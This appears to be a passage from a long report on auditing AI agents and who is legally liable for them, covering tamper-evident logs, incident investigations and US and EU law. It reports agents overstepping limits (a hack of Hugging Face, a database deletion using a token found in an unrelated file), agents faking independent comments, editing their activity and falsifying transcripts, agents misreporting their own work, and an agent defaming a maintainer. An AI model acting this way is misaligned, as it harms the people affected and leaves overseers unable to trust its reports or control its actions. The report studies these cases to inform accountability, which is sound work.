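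They leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, may contain private information, and may be covered by a developer's contract that forbids customers to log it. The Singapore Consensus and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) both recommend keeping it. The AISI case supports this, since the reasoning revealed that the model had timed Lena Brandt's comment to look independent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* treats the agent's input as even more important, because text that manipulated an agent may exist only briefly. If a web page contained instructions for Harmon to write to everybody and its owner then changed the page, a copy in the agent's log might be the only evidence left.

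### A log that shows when someone has changed it

The freelancer could edit an ordinary log file in seconds. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a number calculated from a piece of data, and in a hash chain each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

Suppose Harmon's log has one entry per day, giving the number of emails sent. A toy hash rule multiplies the previous day's hash by 7, adds the day's number of emails, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first day uses zero as the previous hash. If day 2's hash is 19 and Harmon sends 40 emails on day 3, the total is 19 × 7 + 40 = 173, and the remainder, 76, is day 3's hash.

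| Entry | Emails sent | Hash | Hash if someone changes entry 3 to "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 40 | 76 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 48 | 87 |
| 5 | 6 | 51 | 33 |

If the freelancer changes 40 emails to 4, the hash of 76 no longer fits entry 3. The hashes of entries 4 and 5 no longer fit either, because they depend on entry 3's hash. The freelancer can recalculate all three, but the last hash then becomes 33, and anyone who wrote down 51 on the fifth day will notice. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since 137 emails would give the same hash as 40. SHA-256, the hash function that Bindschaedler and colleagues use, produces numbers of up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

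A hash-chained log is protected only if somebody else holds a copy of it or a record of its latest hash. Anyone with the only copy can recalculate the whole chain, cut off the last few entries, or delete the file. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore keep a second copy of the log elsewhere or publish its hashes on a blockchain. Their prototype published one hash for every hundred entries, at $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so cost is a poor excuse for not keeping such a log. It added about 48 millionths of a second to each action and detected all the edits, deletions and reorderings they tried, mostly on artificial workloads. They add that a company auditing itself can manage without a blockchain if it uses storage that nobody can overwrite.

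A more serious limitation is that the chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If Harmon's software records 4 emails when 40 went out, every hash will still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues promise only that nobody can secretly change what the recorder received, not that it received everything. Once an intruder controls the machine, any new entry may be false. Publishing a hash also doesn't oblige anyone to produce the log. If the freelancer deletes the log, the hash proves only that a record once existed, not what it contained.

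The mail provider's own log would show forty messages regardless. Two matching logs kept by parties with different interests are probably better evidence than one log whose hashes all verify. However, the provider could not show who had wanted the messages sent.

### Working from the outside: MJ Rathbun

Shambaugh had records only of what the agent did on GitHub. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity, and Shambaugh extended the method to find the 59-hour stretch. He also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have suggested where the operator lived. But the agent had spent much of its time responding to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when Americans use GitHub.

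He found a few clues in the writing, as he explains on The Shamblog. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight apostrophes, so someone probably wrote the statement in a word processor. These clues suggest that the statement and the posts had different authors, but they don't show who ordered the attack or provide a name.

While the operator was still unknown, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would rule out pranksters by showing that the person controlled the account, but that person could still lie about what had happened on it. Shambaugh also wanted the history of the personality file, which might have shown when "Don't stand down" was added and perhaps by whom. The operator shared the file's text but not its change history.

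How the operator set up and instructed the agent is therefore known only from the confession. An investigator with legal powers could have learned more. GitHub requires an email address for an account, and the mail provider might have had a phone number or a payment record. The companies behind the models would have received the operator's messages to the agent as part of its input, and might still have had some of them. But until the operator came forward, nobody else knew that there were several such companies, or which ones they were.

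### Working from the inside: miraholt31

The agent had edited its activity on GitHub to look harmless, but the transcripts on UK AISI's own systems still contained the original steps in order. They showed that one agent had written the comments of both miraholt31 and Lena Brandt. AISI also used the transcripts to check all 122 runs for similar behaviour, first with automated scans and then with its own experts.

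The network alert didn't depend on anything the agent had written. It pointed to a particular machine, so the team could go straight to that machine's transcripts. Without the transcripts, AISI would have known that data had left but not what the agent was trying to do.

Both kinds of record let AISI trace its own agent to the accounts. GitHub would have found it harder to trace the accounts to AISI, because the agent had used Tor.

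Outside investigators have a harder time even when the operator cooperates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and had the right to redact their report. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. METR estimates that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they used to coordinate. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests and no large-scale cover-up.

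Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the three investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using computing credits worth about $400,000. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Anthropic also used its own model when it searched 481 million transcripts, with a simple filter picking out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Even when an operator has a complete log, the public may therefore learn what an agent did only through another AI's summary.

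METR also could not question the main model involved, or run replays like the ones Anthropic ran with Mythos 5, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident. Recording a model's version is much less useful if nobody can run that version again.

### Asking the agent

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates what an agent writes about its work, in plans and reports, from the log of the tool calls it executed. The two often differ. Asking the agent Paul Harmon why it sent the emails would be much quicker than reading the log, but its answer may not match what the log shows.

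*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions. Of the episodes in which an agent's behaviour departed from what the programmer wanted, 22.58% were inaccurate self-reports. Most of the problem episodes wasted time and reduced trust rather than causing damage. An agent that overstates its work usually has the correct information available, because the results of its tool calls are part of its input. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and 10.3% of them involved an agent misdescribing what it had done. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. People mostly post about agents when something goes wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents' reports are accurate.

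*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested whether agents report a security problem they have set off themselves. In the trials where an agent ran planted code, 74% of the agents mentioned a risk at some point. Most of their final reports left the risk out, and some that mentioned the problem falsely denied that the code had run. The researchers knew this only because they kept separate logs that the agents did not write.

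Questioning an agent afterwards is also difficult, because its answers can change with when and how it is asked. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to upload the malicious package, it said they might in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that its answer was a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back only 7% of the time.

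An investigator could thus get quite different answers from the same model by asking at a different time or in different words. Anthropic still trusts the model's reasoning and answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That seems reasonable for a laboratory that can ask the question hundreds of times and compare the answers with a transcript. The volunteer could ask Harmon only once or twice and would have nothing to compare the answer with.

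### What European law will require

The EU AI Act's rules on logs apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into certain regulated products. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

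An agent that screened job applicants for the bakeries would probably be covered. Paul Harmon and MJ Rathbun would not be, because proposing fixes to free software isn't on the list. The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI is much broader, so the freelancer may have to label Harmon's emails without having to record why Harmon sent them.

The logging duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Data Protection Report, 2026).

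Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them. And a log doesn't help much if nobody looks at it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that the Act treats human oversight, under Article 14, as a separate duty from logging. It also quotes a voluntary security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. For security-critical actions that an agent initiates, the standard says the log should record who approved the action, when, and with what result. The general wording of Article 12 doesn't include this requirement.

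### The privacy cost

A log that could explain the forty emails would contain forty people's addresses and any replies. If Harmon had access to the bakeries' orders, it might also contain customers' names and where they live. Most of these people never chose to deal with an agent. Replacing their names with codes would only partly protect them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

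Otsuka and colleagues think tracing and privacy would conflict even if records were stored carefully, because an investigator needs to link events across agents and over time, while privacy requires that nobody can. They know of no framework that achieves both.

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their chain contains only hashes and a few basic details. The recorder encrypts the contents of each entry under a separate key and stores them elsewhere, so if an auditor needs three entries out of a thousand, the operator can hand over three keys. But tool names and times of use stay readable, and each batch has a master key that unlocks every entry in it. A court that ordered the freelancer to hand over that key would get everything in the batch, including the bakery customers' addresses.

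Because the contents are separate from the chain, the freelancer could erase old customer data without breaking any hashes. An investigator who arrived after that could confirm that nobody had altered the log, but could not read the entries that explained the emails.

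## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does?

The volunteer cannot sue Paul Harmon, because an AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own money, pay damages or serve a sentence, and courts treat it as a tool through which somebody acted. Good records might show what Harmon did and why, but a court would still have to decide whether the freelancer, the bakery owner, the model's developer or GitHub is legally responsible. That depends largely on what the claimant or prosecutor has to prove. A hotel enforcing a booking seldom needs to prove what anyone was thinking, while someone suing for negligence has to prove carelessness. A prosecutor usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when no human knew what the agent was about to do.

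### Blaming the software

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for that person are the same as with any other instrument.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline tried a different argument, that it was not liable for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this. The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible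 for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy in one respect, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and Moffatt knew whom to sue.

California has since ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so the claimant still has to prove every part of an existing claim. The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another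 person was partly to blame.

In a Californian court, the freelancer could not argue that Harmon acted by itself, but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent that fixes delivery dates to attack somebody's reputation. The two arguments can sound much alike, and judges will have to decide when the second is just the first reworded.

### Contracts that nobody read

US contract law already covers software that acts unattended. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no individual knew about it or read the terms. The drafters foresaw that AI might learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts,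 as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

A claimant therefore has to prove that there was an agreement and that the program's act counts as the defendant's. With a human assistant, there are two main ways to prove the second point. An assistant has actual authority to do what the employer has told them they may do. They have apparent authority to do something if the employer's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe they may do it. For example, an employer who gives someone the title of purchasing manager may be bound by an order that exceeds a spending limit the seller didn't know about.

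Strictly, these doctrines apply to people, and the *Restatement* excludes programs. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts should apply them to AI agents anyway. In their view, deciding to deploy an agent supplies the intention that a contract needs, and whoever gives the agent a broad mandate takes the risk of how it uses its discretion. They had pairs of AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The agents always reached agreement, but they made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. An employer is generally responsible when a human negotiator does this within the scope of the job, and Gervais and Nay see no reason to treat the deployer of an AI more leniently.

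Mistakes in automated contracts are harder to deal with. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led to automated trades in which B2C2, a trading firm, sold Ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. A court can set a contract aside if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but only programs had been involved in these trades. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at what B2C2's programmer had known and expected when writing the software. The programmer had not been trying to exploit anybody's error, so B2C2 won.

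The Singapore test worked because B2C2's program did exactly what its programmer had written. Nobody wrote the steps that lead a language model to choose a particular hotel room, and the people who trained the model knew nothing about the hotel. A court that applied the test to Alice's planner would struggle to find a programmer whose state of mind was relevant.

### A suite for £900

Suppose Alice tells her planner to spend no more than £600, and it books a non-refundable suite for £900. For simplicity, assume US state law applies. Whether Alice owes the hotel the money depends mostly on what the hotel could see.

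| What the hotel received | Is Alice bound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An order from her own logged-in account, with her saved card | Very probably | The hotel could not tell that the order was not hers |
| A delegation token for hotel bookings, with no price limit | Probably | She approved a permission wide enough to cover the suite |
| A delegation token with a £600 limit | Probably not | The hotel could read the limit |
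| An order that hidden text on the hotel's own page induced | Probably not | The hotel cannot rely on an order it obtained by a trick |

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, such as a typing error that a website gave them no chance to correct. That doesn't help Alice, because her own program made the mistake. Disputing the charge might not help either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a charge isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had apparent authority, and Alice may have given the planner that authority when she gave it her card.

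If she has to pay the hotel, her best claim is against the operator, the company that runs the planner. She would argue that the company had promised her an assistant that follows instructions. She would have to prove what she typed and what the planner did, and the company has most of the records. Its terms may also limit what it owes her.

*Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked the assistant Instinct to find restaurants with free tables. Instinct booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel runs EqualAI, an organisation that promotes AI governance, which recently had executives work through a simulated crisis involving agents. In the exercise, the imaginary company's supplier contracts did not cover who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

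Alice would find it harder to hold the model's developer liable. She probably has no contract with it, so she would have to sue for negligence and prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The main difficulty is that American courts often reject negligence claims by people who, like Alice, have lost money but suffered no injury or loss of property. Foreseeability would be less of a problem, since it is well known that models sometimes ignore instructions.

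If a travel site passed the order on to the hotel, Alice has little to complain about to the site, unless it ignored a limit it had received or described the room as refundable. In most versions of this story, somebody is legally responsible. But Alice pays first, and recovering her £300 from a company may cost her more than £300.

### An accusation that nobody read

Suppose that Paul Harmon, after the volunteer rejects its fix, publishes a blog post falsely claiming that the volunteer takes bribes from a rival project. No human reads the post before it goes up, and the volunteer loses a consulting job because of it.

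To win a defamation case in the United States, the volunteer must show that Harmon's post made a false statement of fact about them, that the defendant published it to others, and that the defendant was at fault. A private individual usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true. In many cases the claimant must also prove harm, and the volunteer's lost job would count.

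An accusation of bribery is clearly a statement of fact, but real cases may be less clear. *The bot that bit back* (2026), an article on the website of HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, describes how MJ Rathbun's post portrayed Scott Shambaugh as insecure and protecting his influence. Much of that is opinion, for which American law gives no remedy. Shambaugh would have had to show that the agent's factual errors themselves damaged his reputation.

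The freelancer, as Harmon's operator, is the obvious defendant. Their liability depends on whether they were careless in giving Harmon a blog and letting it publish without review. It would help the volunteer's case if Harmon's persona file contained orders like MJ Rathbun's "Don't stand down", while a bland file would help the freelancer. Since the attack on Shambaugh was widely reported in February, it has become harder for the freelancer to argue that nobody could have foreseen this.

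If the volunteer counts as a public figure among programmers, the claim may well fail. The volunteer would have to prove that the freelancer knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it, and people can't doubt a post they haven't read. An operator who checks nothing is therefore in a better legal position than one who skims each post and lets a dubious one through. The US Supreme Court has accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but merely failing to investigate does not. An operator who explains, "I was curious to see what it would do," has probably only failed to investigate.

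The freelancer's position gets worse once somebody complains. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a man told a California bartender about a message on the lavatory wall that defamed his wife, and the bar left it there. The appeal court held that a jury could find that the bar's owner had republished the message by failing to remove it. By the same reasoning, an operator who learns that an agent's post is false and leaves it online may become responsible for it from then on. MJ Rathbun's operator knew that people were reacting badly and left the post up, which may be easier to prove than what the operator intended beforehand.

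English law would be more favourable to the volunteer. A claimant there must show serious harm to their reputation but need not prove that the main publisher was careless. The argument would be about whether the freelancer published the post.

**The principal.** The bakery owner is probably not liable, because she hired a freelancer to look after a website and clients are not generally liable for independent contractors' wrongs. It would be different if she had asked for the attack or approved it afterwards. If the freelancer had been her employee, she might have been liable for what the employee did with the agent at work, even if she had never heard of Paul Harmon.

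In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered whether a developer was liable for its chatbot's false statement about a person. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the claim, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent, given its efforts to reduce errors and warn users.

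Readers of Harmon's blog never saw any such warning, so the first ground would not protect the developer, but the second might. The volunteer would have to identify something the developer should have done but didn't, and show that doing it would have prevented the post. If the freelancer had switched between several companies' models, the volunteer would first have to find out which model wrote the accusation.

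**The platform.** GitHub hosts the blog. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material someone else provided, even after a complaint. Gervais and Nay describe how courts have begun to narrow this immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeal court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. But GitHub neither wrote nor recommended Harmon's post, and Section 230 most clearly covers hosting. In the European Union, a host can lose its protection if it knows that material is illegal and does not act quickly, so a complaint would carry more weight there.

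That leaves the freelancer as the only realistic defendant in the United States, and the evidence of carelessness is mostly on the freelancer's server.

### Is an agent a defective product?

Under product liability, an injured person can hold a manufacturer liable by showing that its product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without proving carelessness. For decades American courts refused to apply product liability to software, which they treated as information. They had reasoned similarly about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill from mushrooms they had picked and eaten after consulting an encyclopaedia, and the court held that the book's contents were not a product.

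Gervais and Nay see this changing. Their main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge let the case continue, focusing on how the company had designed the chatbot and whether the harm was foreseeable. The ruling decided only whether the claim could go ahead, and Gervais and Nay warn against reading too much into it.

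The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and expressly includes AI systems. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. These rules could help the volunteer, because missing evidence is usually the biggest problem.

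However, the Directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as Alice's £300 and the volunteer's consulting fee, or damage to reputation. If the attack made the volunteer ill, that might count. Even then, the publisher of a hobbyist's agent software could avoid liability, because the Directive exempts free software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

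*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with a password or similar credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database and its backups. This took about nine seconds. Lost data is the kind of damage an agent is most likely to cause, but the Directive would not have covered this loss because the data belonged to a business.

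The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help with claims that require fault. Under it, courts could in some cases have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's law still governs these claims, so a volunteer in Germany and one in Portugal may have to prove different things about the same blog post.

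### Crimes without a criminal

An attacker who tells an agent to break into a company is as guilty as one who uses any other tool. The difficulty arises when nobody gave the order, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires that a person "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but the access must still be intentional. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September.

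British law has a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. The agent behind miraholt31 briefly got into the isolated environment where Sinan Can Demir was testing its code. Nobody at AISI intended that or knew of it at the time, so its staff do not seem to have committed this offence, however poor their monitoring was.

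The Ninth Circuit, the first American appeals court to consider AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), widened the gap a little. Amazon had sued Perplexity after threats failed to stop Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, from shopping on Amazon's site. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought the customers' consent made no difference because Amazon had not consented. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

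WSGR, a law firm that advises technology companies, explains the appeal court's reasoning. Comet runs on the customer's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, with Comet's help. Comet itself could not be accessing Amazon under the CFAA, because the law concerns access by a person, and a tool is not a person "however advanced it is".

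This works for a customer who wants to buy socks. But suppose that Alice's planner, running in her browser, looks for a discount and gets into a part of a hotel's site that she never mentioned. On the court's reasoning, the planner's company did not access the site, because its servers never connected to it. Alice did access it, but not intentionally, so the CFAA would make nobody liable for the break-in.

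The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and left other claims open, such as tort claims. The ruling might not protect an agent like Meta's Muse, which shops from the company's own cloud servers and so connects to the site directly.

Gervais and Nay have a partial answer to the problem of intent. For many crimes, recklessness is enough, meaning the defendant knew about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. They suggest that courts examine the decision to deploy the agent, which a human made, rather than the moment of harm. Legislatures could also make it an offence to deploy an agent in a way that endangers others, even if no harm results. They still regard criminal law as a last resort, and worry that stretching the idea of a guilty mind would discredit it.

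Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to apply this idea to hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced a bill that would make agents' operators and developers liable in criminal and civil cases. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

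The second test is much stricter. Every leading developer knows that its models can hack, so a case against one would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. An operator who never learned what the agent could do might avoid liability, much like the operator who never reads the blog. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the volunteer.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California's courts may rule on some of this before Congress acts. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents. LASST wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). It was not the victim of the attack and isn't asking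 for damages.

LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could help either side. If an agent is a tool and the person using it is the one who gains access, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, since it was running the agents and no outside customer was involved. But the state law requires knowledge, and AB 316 does not remove that requirement, so LASST has to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. If OpenAI's records confirm this, LASST's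 case is strong. If staff found out only afterwards, LASST may have to argue that running hacking agents in a poorly contained test environment amounts to knowledge, which is much harder to win. The Ninth Circuit also read the state law narrowly, which could help OpenAI, but California's courts don't have to follow a federal court's interpretation of state law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. It focuses on OpenAI's conduct before the attack, which avoids having to prove that any human intended the break-in. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its business practices, according to the Associated Press's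 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying the case singles it out for a problem "every major AI lab" faces. Judges consider industry practice when they decide what was reasonable, but a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it.

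Both suits are at an early stage, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over the summer's break-ins. Experts disagree about whether they could, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found no clear answer under existing American law. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. By early December, House Democrats wanted new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

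### Ferguson on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also thinks that existing law is enough for now. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, usually without having to prove that a company intended harm. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that nobody would blame a tool for following a person's instructions. Brinsa reports that Ferguson also said that when companies have claimed an AI escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told.

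That last claim goes too far, because PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules and the agent broke them. But Ferguson's legal conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, because people still gave the agent the means to do damage. Somebody left a token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's system did not require a second confirmation before a deletion.

Ferguson has argued for limits on developers' liability. Two years earlier, he had dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. By that standard, the FTC would not hold the company whose model Paul Harmon runs on responsible unless the company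 had some warning about the freelancer.

His remarks are not law, but the FTC has started to act. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised each task, and within what limits, to satisfy the FTC. Those logs would also help other claimants. The FTC can't do much directly for Alice or the volunteer, because private individuals cannot sue under the statute it enforces.

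### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers and users can no longer predict what the machine will do, so blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Stan (2026) made much the same point in August about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan wrote that the law would have been clear if a person had broken in, but nobody could yet say who was liable when an agent did.

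Gervais and Nay think the gap mostly disappears once people stop looking for a mind in the agent. Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct, convict corporations, which have no minds, and make employers pay for things that employees did without their knowledge. The owner of a dog known to bite is liable if it bites again, and nobody has to prove what the dog intended. Courts could likewise attribute an agent's conduct to the people who built and deployed it. Some critics might object that this effectively treats the agent as a person. Gervais and Nay reply that a human or a company is always ultimately responsible, and that the agent gains no rights.

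Gervais and Nay list five factors for courts to weigh: how independently the agent acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The fourth could matter a great deal to the volunteer, because they would let the court draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled an agent and cannot explain what it did. That would give the freelancer a reason to keep good logs, which at present mostly help the other side.

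Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument. They had an AI agent build a piece of server software while the researchers' system broke things around it. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. They infer that people who deploy agents can no longer claim to be surprised when an agent keeps going. But carrying on with a programming task is very different from making up a bribery allegation, and a court would want to know whether the freelancer could have foreseen the allegation. An agent's persistence also depends on its instructions, as Anthropic found when it gave its research model permission to abandon a broken exercise.

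Their use of employment law is also a proposal, not current doctrine. An employer's liability for an employee's conduct depends on the employee having committed a wrong, which often means that the employee was careless or dishonest. The law does not treat an AI agent as capable of being either. Courts would have to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it, and the *Restatement* does not require this.

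HIIG's article distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for making or running a system that can produce such statements. In the case of Harmon's accusation, the first requires a person who wrote, approved or knowingly kept the words about bribery, while the second requires only a person who let an agent publish unreviewed attacks. The article suggests that holding someone responsible for the system may be fairer when no human decided what the agent would say.

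Bonta's lawsuit and the developer's half of the Hawley–Murphy bill both rest on responsibility for a system. Hawley argued for it at the September hearing, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." But it also reaches people who meant no harm and did not know what their agent was doing. Applied strictly, it would make a student with a home-made agent liable for every false sentence the agent published, however carefully the student had set it up. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be less harsh, and it would remove the advantage that operators now gain by not checking what their agents do.

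HIIG's analysis adds that several parties may share responsibility for a customised agent. It cites the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Those rules might make such attacks rarer, but they would not compensate the person attacked.

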